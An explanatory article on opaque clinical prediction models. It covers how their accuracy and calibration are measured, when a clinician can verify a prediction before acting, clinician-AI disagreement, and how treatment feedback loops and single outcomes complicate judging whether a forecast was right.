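# The black-box problem in clinical AI: what can be checked before the outcome is known

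## What an opaque clinical model is and how its accuracy is measured

The black-box problem in clinical AI arises when software estimates a patient's risk or gives a diagnosis and the people involved in the patient's care cannot follow how it did so. Doctors use these outputs to decide whom to scan, treat or watch more closely, so they need a reason to accept or reject them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, collect the main ethical worries from the literature. The worries are that a clinician who cannot follow how the software reached an output may not be justified in accepting it, may miss bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with the software.

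### What a clinical prediction model does

A clinical prediction model takes in facts about a patient, called predictors, and calculates a probability. The predictors may be age and blood pressure, laboratory results, a heart tracing or the pixels of a scan. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of these models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that an event will happen later. A neural network that reads X-rays is a prediction model, but so are many tools older than the current wave of AI, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures.

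Breast screening has an example of each kind, and both use the same mammogram. A detection model finds and scores suspicious regions in the image to help find a cancer that is already there. A risk model takes a mammogram on which radiologists found nothing and estimates the chance that cancer will appear in the next few years. Clairity Breast, a risk model on the US market, turns a screening mammogram into a five-year risk percentage. Its makers do not intend it to be part of the radiologist's reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

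### Where opacity comes from

An opaque model, or black box, is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hatherley and colleagues list another source of opacity, the observer's lack of technical training. These sources call for different remedies.

A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret for commercial or legal reasons, even if the model itself is quite simple. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary alert that comes with a widely used hospital record system. Publishing the model would remove this kind of opacity. A model can also be opaque to readers who lack training. A doctor who has never studied statistics may not understand a regression equation that a colleague reads at a glance, but teaching can fix that. Complexity is harder to deal with because it makes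 a model opaque to experts too. A logistic regression with ten predictors has only ten weights and a constant, so a person with a calculator can trace any output. A deep neural network may have millions of weights, none of which stands for anything a doctor would recognise. Collins and colleagues note that flexible machine-learning methods typically yield no simple equation and sometimes leave it unclear which predictors the model uses.

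Some models are more opaque than others. A single decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, but an ensemble, which pools the outputs of many simpler models, can become a black box (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*). Mammography models also vary in opacity. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) tested two publicly available models whose developers had trained them "in a fully black-box manner", directly from image to score, and two commercial models that first extract features a radiologist would know, such as suspicious regions and breast texture, and then combine them. Someone who saw the scores for these features would know part of how the model reached its result, but not how the software arrived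 at each score.

Hatherley and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, distinguish two kinds of opacity that can result from a model's complexity. A model has training opacity when experts cannot tell how the training data produced its parameters, which are its final numerical weights. It has inference opacity when experts cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output. Neural networks usually have both. They learn from small batches of data in sequence, and changing the order of the batches can change the final weights, so nobody can work out the final model from the data. The trained network also has too many weights for anyone to hold in mind.

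A model can be opaque even when its training is open to inspection. In a decision tree with a million branches, for example, each branching point might come from a simple count over the training data. Anyone could recompute any one of those points, but no one could take in all the paths and explain in general why patients end up where they do.

Inference opacity makes it hard for a clinician to find out why a patient got a particular score. Training opacity has more to do with what the model learned. For example, the model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, cite a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

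### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Writers on the subject use these words loosely and sometimes interchangeably, which has caused much confusion.

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Padmanabhan and colleagues put linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based models in this class and compare them to the scoring systems that clinicians already use. However, a model of one of these types can still be too large for anyone to follow, such as a decision tree with a million branches.

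A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. Common forms are SHAP, which divides a patient's predicted risk into a contribution from each predictor, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The model itself remains opaque, so the explanation may not match what the model computed. The degree to which it matches is called faithfulness, which is not a concern for a readable model because it needs no separate explanation.

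Transparency about development covers which patients supplied a model's data, what its designers chose to predict and why, how they looked for bias, and how they tested the result. It is independent of the other two. A company could publish every weight of a neural network and a full history of its training, and the network would still have inference opacity. A hospital could also use a five-item score that anyone can add up without anyone knowing which patients it was developed from.

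### How researchers measure accuracy

To illustrate the standard measures of accuracy, suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model estimates each patient's probability of developing sepsis and sends an alert when that probability passes a fixed level, called the decision threshold.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
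|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten of the alerts a nurse answers are therefore false. The 95 false alarms outnumber the 40 true ones because there are 19 times as many patients without the condition as with it.

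Positive predictive value therefore depends heavily on how common the condition is. In wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would send 8 true alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 7% of its alerts would be right. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide because it also depends on how common the condition is. In the original example it is 89.5%, while a model that never sent an alert would score 95%.

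These figures all apply to a single threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, pairing each of the 50 patients who develop sepsis with each of the 950 who do not gives 47,500 pairs. An AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranks about 40,400 of them correctly.

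On 20,187 Swedish screening examinations, Wang and colleagues found that the best models detected cancer with an AUROC of 0.92. For cancers that appeared within two years of a negative screen, the best risk model reached 0.81. With its threshold set at 90% specificity, as in the sepsis example, that model flagged just under half of the 217 women with these cancers, so a model with an AUROC above 0.8 can still miss about half of the cases.

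Doctors need predicted risks to be calibrated as well as correctly ranked. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get an estimate low enough to direct her away from the surgery she needs. Conversely, a sepsis model that gave all 1,000 inpatients a risk of 5% would match the observed frequency exactly but could not distinguish any patient from any other.

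Calibration matters most where a probability triggers an action, and choosing the threshold for that action is a medical judgement. Doctors often use ADNEX with a 10% threshold for advanced surgery. In the analysis of Van Calster and colleagues, this means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians they consulted in different countries gave thresholds from 5% (up to nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). Different women would have advanced surgery at each threshold, even though the model and its accuracy stayed the same. The group therefore holds that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful, and recommends that researchers also report a measure of clinical utility, which weighs the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm.

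All of these numbers come from patients whose outcomes are already known, and they depend on which patients are used. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as its training data, for example by holding some back from training. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different place or time. ADNEX was developed on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study externally validated it on 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, where its AUROC was 0.91.

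A model that does well where it was built may do less well elsewhere or in later years. Basile and colleagues note that a model built at a single heart centre may learn the quirks of that centre's scanner, and that a model which predicts deaths well today may be obsolete in five years as treatment changes. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the term "evaluation".

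### Models in use in 2026

In 2026, newer kinds of clinical AI are used alongside older ones. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe task-specific predictive models, language models that summarise records or suggest diagnoses, multimodal systems that combine images with text and other data, and agents that use outside tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The choice of method for a predictive model tends to depend on the type of data. Basile and colleagues associate ensembles with tables of laboratory values and patient characteristics, and deep neural networks with images.

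Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from 2023 to 2025. They caution that authorisation is not adoption, and the AI that hospitals report using is rather different. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals reported predictive AI built into their electronic records, and 92% of those hospitals used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, the most common use. Generative AI was less common in the same survey, at 31.5% of hospitals according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, though it has probably spread a good deal since.

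The debate over black boxes developed around predictive models. The measures above fit these models best because the models produce a number that someone can later compare with an outcome. A language model's written answer often comes with no probability, and Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent text gives little insight into where a claim came from or how far to trust it.

### Four responses

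Much of the disagreement about opaque models is over what clinicians should rely on when they cannot verify a particular prediction, meaning establish whether it is correct, before making a decision. One answer is to use interpretable models, whose reasoning a clinician can inspect directly. Another is to keep the opaque model and add post hoc explanations, which give the clinician some evidence about what drove the output. A third is to leave the model opaque and base trust on how well it has performed on patients whose outcomes are known. A fourth is for developers to disclose their data, design choices and testing, so that outsiders can judge how the model was made even if nobody can follow how it reached a particular output. A hospital can combine these answers, and Hatherley and colleagues argue that no single one will solve the whole problem.

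## Why a single prediction cannot be checked when it is made

A doctor can check some of a model's answers by looking again or ordering a test, but nobody can check a forecast until the time it refers to has passed. If the model is also opaque, the doctor seems to have nothing to go on. The argument against using opaque models for forecasts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician should act on a prediction only with good reason to think it is right for the patient in question.
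2. Such a reason can come only from verifying the prediction or from following how the model reached it.
3. A clinician cannot follow how an opaque model reached its prediction.
4. A clinician cannot verify a forecast before having to act on it.
5. Therefore, a clinician should not act on an opaque model's forecast.

Advocates of interpretable models can accept all four premises. They avoid the conclusion by replacing the model with one the clinician can follow. Those who favour post hoc explanations dispute premise 3. They think a clinician who knows roughly which predictors drove a score can follow the model well enough.

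Those who rely on tested performance reject premise 2 because they think a model's record on thousands of earlier patients is a reason to trust its prediction for the next one, much as doctors prescribe lithium because it works, without needing to know why. Open development also weakens premise 2, because outsiders who know whose data went into a model and how its makers tested it have some reason to trust or distrust its output. If a simple model is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure would also make premise 3 false for that model.

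Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly sorts the remedies for opacity into explanation, interpretability by design, and reliabilism, which bases trust on a model's reliability. None of the responses requires denying premise 4. That premise is true of forecasts by definition, but much of clinical AI does not make forecasts.

### Which answers a clinician can check in time

The argument depends on whether a prediction can be checked before the doctor has to decide. The tasks below are ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

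| Question put to the model | How someone can check the answer | Wait | In time for the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fracture on this X-ray? | A radiologist looks at the spot again | Minutes | Yes |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | Biopsy | Days | Usually |
| Which organism is in this patient's blood? | Blood culture | Up to 2–3 days | No, but the doctor can change the treatment |
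| Will this inpatient develop sepsis? | Watching the patient | Hours | No |
| Will this patient die within a year? | Follow-up | Up to a year | No |
| Will this woman develop breast cancer within five years? | Follow-up | Up to five years | No |

The argument is weak for the cases at the top of the table. When a model marks a possible fracture, the radiologist can look for it in the image, so how the model found it hardly matters. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, compares this to a spellchecker, which points out mistakes that a writer missed but can then recognise. Chan otherwise criticises black boxes because he thinks doctors owe patients an explanation of their diagnosis and treatment. He would allow doctors to use them only as a "co-pilot" whose answers they can confirm independently, or for patients in dire straits. He defines confirmation fairly loosely, and includes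 drawing on professional experience or knowledge of clinical studies. Experience can make a forecast more or less believable, but it cannot confirm one the way a second look at the image can confirm a fracture.

Some diagnoses are also hard to check in time. Patients with septic shock need antimicrobial drugs at once, but blood cultures can take 48 to 72 hours (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025, *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*). Doctors at the group's hospital must therefore guess whether to cover a resistant bacterium or a fungus. They cannot cover everything, because routine use of the broadest drugs breeds resistance without clearly improving survival. The largest study the group discusses included more than 12,000 bloodstream infections and used a deep learning model to detect *Candida*, a fungus, mostly from routine laboratory results. The model's positive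 predictive value was 16%, so about five in six of the patients it flagged had a bacterial infection instead. Although the infection is already present, the doctor giving the first dose can't check the diagnosis any better than a forecast. Unlike the outcome of a forecast, though, the culture result arrives soon enough to correct the treatment.

Negative diagnoses can also be harder to check than positive ones. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use the example of a doctor who can learn whether a disease is present only by taking a biopsy. If a model wrongly classifies a lesion as harmless and the doctor accepts the result, no biopsy follows and the mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. A radiologist can quickly recheck a region that the software marked, but would have to read the whole image to confirm that it missed nothing. So even in diagnosis,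 the argument that a prediction cannot be checked when it is made still partly holds for negative results.

A prediction is hardest to check when there is no visible finding to re-examine. When Clairity Breast gives a five-year risk for a mammogram on which radiologists found nothing, there is no suspicious spot to look at again. Waiting to see whether the woman gets cancer may not help much either, because a risk of 20% is compatible with both outcomes. Only the outcomes of many women with similar scores can show whether the figure was about right. Treatment given in the meantime can also change the outcome.

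### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation usually does not help when a direct check is impossible. Its thesis is that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Fok and Weld measure improvement by "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The thesis covers only single decisions, and they accept that explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model during development.

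In their main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person can trust the answer blindly, ignore it or solve the whole maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. The person then accepts the answers that pass this check and only has to solve the mazes where the AI was wrong. This can help even when the AI is less accurate than the person. Suppose a system is right only 10% of the time on a task with many possible answers, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the system is right, the two together will be right 82% of the time (10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

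Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to a certificate in computer science. For some problems, every known method of finding a solution can take enormous work, but checking a proposed solution is quick. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 40 points has about 12 billion billion possible colourings, but anyone can check a finished colouring, which is the certificate, by looking at each connection once. The comparison is loose because mazes are not nearly this hard for a computer, but for a person the gap between solving and checking is similar.

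The maze also shows the limits of such explanations. A highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. Fok and Weld conjecture that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them does not help much, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

Most explanations of clinical predictions don't let a doctor verify the answer, as the maze path does. A list of the predictors that raised a patient's score may faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for an isolated decision. They grant that an explanation can sometimes expose a serious flaw, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. But models often make mistakes for believable reasons, and an answer reached for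 a bad reason may still be right. A doctor who rejects the model's answer must then work out the case without it.

In support, they tabulate 29 results from 25 earlier papers. In 21 of them, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, they judged that it did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. In the remaining three, the team also outperformed both, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did just as well, so the explanation may have added nothing. The five successes were all mazes or question-answering tasks. The failures include the only clinical entry, on sepsis treatment, and every task of forecasting what people or markets will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

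This pattern is weaker evidence than a test of the thesis would be. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the successful tasks differ from the others in other ways too. For example, people may be better at puzzles and trivia than at predicting crime.

### What newer studies add

The studies in the table all date from 2023 or earlier. Later experiments, mostly outside medicine, have tested more directly whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for how well a language model's written justifications help readers do this. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that readers judged correctly and incorrectly before seeing the justification. A reader who accepted every answer would score 0.5, and one who judged every answer correctly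 would score 1. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to produce justifications that were less useful for catching errors. Adding outside information, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem, helped, but rewording the justifications did not.

These results fit Fok and Weld's thesis well, since readers improved when they got something to check the answer against. But in most of the work, the readers were other language models. In the one test with people, 19 undergraduates judged answers to mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them.

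*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI answers against a document, relevant passages from the document and explanations written by AI. Both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy overall. However, the passages made people rely on the AI less, while the explanations made them rely on it more, which was associated with missing more of its errors. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests a reason, since users looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to judge. Clinicians may respond similarly. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a system designed to make predictions verifiable raised doctors' confidence without significantly improving their diagnoses.

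Guo and colleagues object to the thesis. They prove that an explanation computed from the patient's data and the model's prediction gives an ideal reasoner no new information, because the reasoner already has both. Real people are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation can still help them notice what is in the data. It might also show a doctor that the model is unreliable in a certain kind of case, which could prompt the doctor to rely on what they know about the patient that the model doesn't. Neither benefit requires the explanation to verify anything.

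Guo and colleagues' evidence includes a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, an experiment that Fok and Weld count as a failure. Highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The two groups disagree partly because Guo and colleagues count any gain over having no explanation, while Fok and Weld also require the person and AI together to outperform the AI alone. But highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by about 7 points, so most of the gain probably did not depend on which words were highlighted. Any highlighting may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which was better at the task than they were.

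The thesis is too strong as a universal rule, but it is a reasonably good guide to when explanations help people catch errors. No explanation can let people check a forecast the way the path lets them check the answer to a maze, because the outcome that would show whether the forecast is right has not happened yet.

### A doctor who disagrees with an alert

Suppose the sepsis model described earlier, whose alerts are right 40 times out of 135, flags a man two days after a routine operation. He is sitting up and eating lunch, and his doctor thinks he is fine.

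The doctor can check the inputs. A loose sensor may have produced the fast heart rate, or a laboratory result may belong to another patient, and either would be a good reason to discount the alert. The doctor can also consider whether the alert is plausible. Surgery itself can raise the white cell count, for example, but if the model is opaque, the doctor cannot tell whether that count affected the score. If the hospital has measured the alert's accuracy on its own patients, the doctor can also look up how often it has been right, which is about 30% of the time.

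None of this shows whether the man is one of the 40 patients who developed sepsis or one of the 95 false alarms. His looking well is evidence, but it is hard to know how strong. Suppose 8 of the 40 looked well at the time of the alert, as did 57 of the 95. His risk would then be 8 in 65, or about 12%, which is much lower than 30% but still more than twice the average inpatient's risk of 5%.

Hospitals seldom have such counts, so the doctor has to guess, and the model's opacity does harm here. If the model has already taken the patient's normal blood pressure and temperature into account, the doctor should not lower the risk much further because of them. If it uses only laboratory results, the normal readings are new information and should count for a lot. A doctor who could read the model would know which inputs it had used. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues more generally that practitioners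 need to understand how a model arrives at its recommendations to decide whether to maintain or change their own judgement.

The doctor may also worry about blame. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, advocates of explainability complain that clinicians are liable for a black box's mistakes but have no reasoning to refute when they want to overrule it. Opponents reply that the software is only one part of a full assessment. That reply works fairly well in the sepsis case, since the doctor can examine the man again in an hour or order another blood test, although waiting for this new evidence could delay treatment he needs. A doctor given a patient's five-year cancer risk has no such option.

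*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three proposed general rules for such disagreements: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. It tests them on the case of a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical, well-validated system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question, and the patient is worried about bleeding because of bad past experiences.

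Pozzi and colleagues find none of the rules satisfactory in general, partly because the doctor and the system may both be wrong, or each partly right. A second doctor might notice something the first one missed but cannot know the outcome either. The patient's worry also affects which risks are worth taking, so even a perfect forecast would not end this disagreement. Chan gives more definite advice, which is that a doctor who still disagrees after consulting a colleague may follow their own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let the patient choose.

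### Krishnan's three problems

The three ethical worries that Hatherley and colleagues collect come from Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020). They are unjustified acceptance, hidden bias and unresolvable disagreement, known respectively as the justification, antidiscrimination and reconciliation problems. Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to ends such as justification and non-discrimination, and that people should look for other means too. She does not conclude from the three problems that clinical models must be interpretable.

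She also doubts that describing how a model works would provide a justification. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparing this to a person who answers a request for reasons by describing "how their neurons are firing".

Her approach works better for some of the problems than for others. A good record on similar patients can do much to justify relying on a model, so premise 2 is the weakest in the argument. A hospital can look for discrimination without knowing how the model works by comparing the model's error rates across groups of patients, provided that each group is large enough and the recorded outcomes are not themselves biased. Reconciliation is harder because it concerns one patient. In the sepsis case, the doctor could start from the model's overall error rate, but could not tell from it whether the prediction already reflected what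 the doctor saw.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think Krishnan dismisses interpretability too quickly. They suggest that it may be worth having for its own sake, or useful for so many purposes that it makes sense to pursue it directly, as people do with money. The sepsis case gives some support to their second suggestion, because knowing the model's predictors would help the doctor both find a faulty input and decide how much weight to give the patient's appearance.

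### Doctors' own forecasts

Nobody can verify a doctor's prognosis when it is made, either. If that ruled out acting on a forecast, doctors could not advise patients on how long they are likely to live, or choose treatments on that basis. Defenders of the argument can answer that a doctor at least gives reasons, so others can follow how the doctor reached the forecast.

But the reasons a doctor gives may not be the real ones. Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, and Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer quickly and justify it afterwards. A doctor's stated reasons may therefore resemble a post hoc explanation. Giacobbe and colleagues report a stronger objection, that expert clinicians respond to subtle cues they cannot fully describe, so predictions should be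 judged on whether they are correct, useful, safe and properly validated. They consider this view incomplete.

Reasons are useful for more than showing that a forecast is right. When a doctor explains a forecast, a relative can mention that the patient was walking unaided last week and ask whether that changes anything. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* deals with decisions to stop treatment that doctors think can no longer help. Poor communication about what to expect, and about the real reason for stopping, is a major cause of disputes over these decisions. A black box may be a bad fit for them even if it predicts death more accurately than doctors do, though the article also discusses the reply that greater accuracy could make up for the missing reasons.

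We may have better evidence for a model's forecasts than for a doctor's, because researchers can run the model on thousands of past patients and count its errors, whereas hospitals rarely keep a record of each doctor's forecasts. Anyone who accepts a doctor's prognosis already accepts some reason other than verification or a faithful account of the reasoning, so the comparison with doctors refutes premise 2 as it stands. It does not show that any given model deserves the same trust. A model's record supports its next forecast only if the next patient resembles the earlier ones in relevant ways, and a clinician who sees only a percentage may be unable to tell whether this is so.

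## Why the outcome may not settle whether the prediction was right

Researchers build a model's record by comparing its forecasts with what later happened to the patients, but the outcome often doesn't show whether a forecast was right. One outcome is weak evidence about a probability, treatment can prevent the predicted event or help to cause it, and the recorded outcome may depend on what doctors already suspected. Readable models have the same problems, but they matter most to people who trust an opaque model because of its record, since those people have little other evidence that it works.

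### One death and a 20% risk

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of dying within a year, and the patient dies. The forecast is compatible with either outcome, and one patient's outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The outcome is still some evidence. If a second model gave the same patient a 10% risk, the death favours the first model by two to one, whereas survival would have favoured the second by only nine to eight.

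Predicted risks are easier to check against the outcomes of many patients. Among 100 patients who each have a 20% risk of dying, we should expect about 20 deaths. If one patient's outcome does not affect another's, the standard deviation, or typical spread around that number, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so anything from 12 to 28 deaths would be unremarkable. Thirty or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the predicted risks were right, so 30 deaths would count against the model. A small ward may never collect enough cases for this check. With 10 such patients, four or more deaths, at least twice the expected number, would happen about 12% of the time even if the predicted risks were right.

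A model can also pass this test and be badly wrong about subgroups. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients die, but 18 of them are among the 50 with poor kidney function. The model was right about the whole group, but its risk estimates were too low for the patients with poor kidney function and too high for the rest. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) calls agreement over the whole group a minimal "sanity check". Even the earlier sepsis model that gave every inpatient a 5% risk would pass it. Dawid therefore describes a stricter test, in which the forecasts must match the observed frequency in every subgroup that someone could identify using the forecaster's own information.

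Even a model that passed the stricter test would not have found each patient's one true risk. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The death rate among men of Sam's age gives one estimate, and the rate among men of his age who smoke gives another. Each added fact makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains deeply problematic as a concept, though useful in practice.

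Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the statistical method, how the predictors were measured and recorded, the hospital that supplied the training data, and the sample of patients. They applied all the models to the same 100 women. The average AUROC was about 0.92, so the models ranked patients well. But even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for a woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. When only the sample of patients varied, the average span was 4 points, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have removed most of the disagreement.

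On average, 11% of the models differed from the majority on which side of the 10% threshold for surgery a woman's risk fell. An operation can show whether her tumour was malignant, but not which of two equally accurate models gave her the right risk. The larger training sets in this experiment were synthetic, but *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found similar disagreement between models in real forecasts. It examined QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular disease, in 3.6 million patients. A model that also allowed for differences between general practices gave most patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% a risk between 7.2% and 13.7%. The two models were equivalent in discrimination and calibration.

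Barreñada and colleagues hold that using such a model can still be justified if it improves decisions across a population, even when its estimate for any one patient is very uncertain. Doctors would then need to know about the uncertainty, but *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* notes that most models give only a single figure.

Developers can also use one model to test another. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models disagree substantially about many people, data can show that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose one model gives 400 patients a risk of about 10% and another gives the same patients about 30%. If 112 of them (28%) die, the first model is clearly wrong about this group. Its developers can add 18 percentage points to its estimates for these patients, which makes it more accurate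 overall, and then look for the next large group on which the models disagree. The process ends fairly quickly, with two models that agree about almost everyone.

This guarantees that the models agree, but Roth and colleagues stress that both may still be wrong because they are missing something. It also requires both sides to accept the same data. Some of Barreñada and colleagues' models disagreed because they were trained on patients from different cities (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), and the method cannot determine which city's patients are the right comparison for a given woman. Roth and colleagues suggest giving more time and expert attention to the few people on whom two models still disagree.

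### When treatment prevents the event

Suppose the doctor in the earlier sepsis example trusts the alert and gives the man antibiotics, and the man never develops sepsis. The antibiotics may have prevented it, or the alert may have been one of the false alarms, and his record would look the same either way.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can become a "victim of its own success". In its example, a model predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give the high-risk patients fluids and hydrocortisone, their blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

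The effect on measured accuracy can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 inpatients, the model flagged 135 patients, including 40 of the 50 who would develop sepsis. Suppose doctors treat everyone the model flags, and this prevents half of those 40 cases.

| Measure | No one acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135 (30%) | 20 of 135 (15%) |
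| Specificity | 855 of 950 (90%) | 855 of 970 (88%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 855 of 865 (99%) | 855 of 865 (99%) |

The model is the same in both columns, and the patients in the second are better off. But a hospital that saw only the second column might conclude that the model had deteriorated and switch it off. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model and altered patient records to simulate doctors who treated more of the flagged patients, with treatments that worked more often. The AUROC fell significantly although the model had not changed. They also proved that the figure in the last row is unaffected as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

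The simplest fix is to test the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. This removes the effect of the alerts but not that of ordinary care, since doctors will still notice and treat some of the same patients. Silent testing also doesn't help once the model is in use. A hospital could then withhold the output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in them, but as Ansari and colleagues point out, this becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the model.

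Their alternative is to estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back. In the table, adding 20 prevented cases to the 20 observed ones restores the original positive predictive value of 40 in 135. The hospital can't observe the prevented cases, so it has to infer them from how much more often doctors now treat patients and how well the treatment works. That inference is sound only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets treatment and who gets sick, which no one can verify from the data. The method also covers only one prediction per patient, whereas sepsis models typically produce several scores an hour.

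A hospital may care more about whether using the alerts helps patients than about whether the alerts were right, and accuracy does not measure that benefit. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) shows that researchers must make strong assumptions to infer how many events a model would prevent from the usual measures, which are calculated from past records. Researchers also cannot measure the benefit by counting how often treatment matched the model's advice. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a doctor might have chosen the same treatment without the model, and that a treatment the doctor intended may never reach the patient.

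The most direct test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give the model to some wards or teams but not others and compare how their patients fare. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial also does not show which individual alerts were right, though that matters less if patients do better where the model is used.

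### When a forecast helps to bring about the event

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but his death doesn't show that the poor prognosis was right, because he would have died after the withdrawal even if it was wrong.

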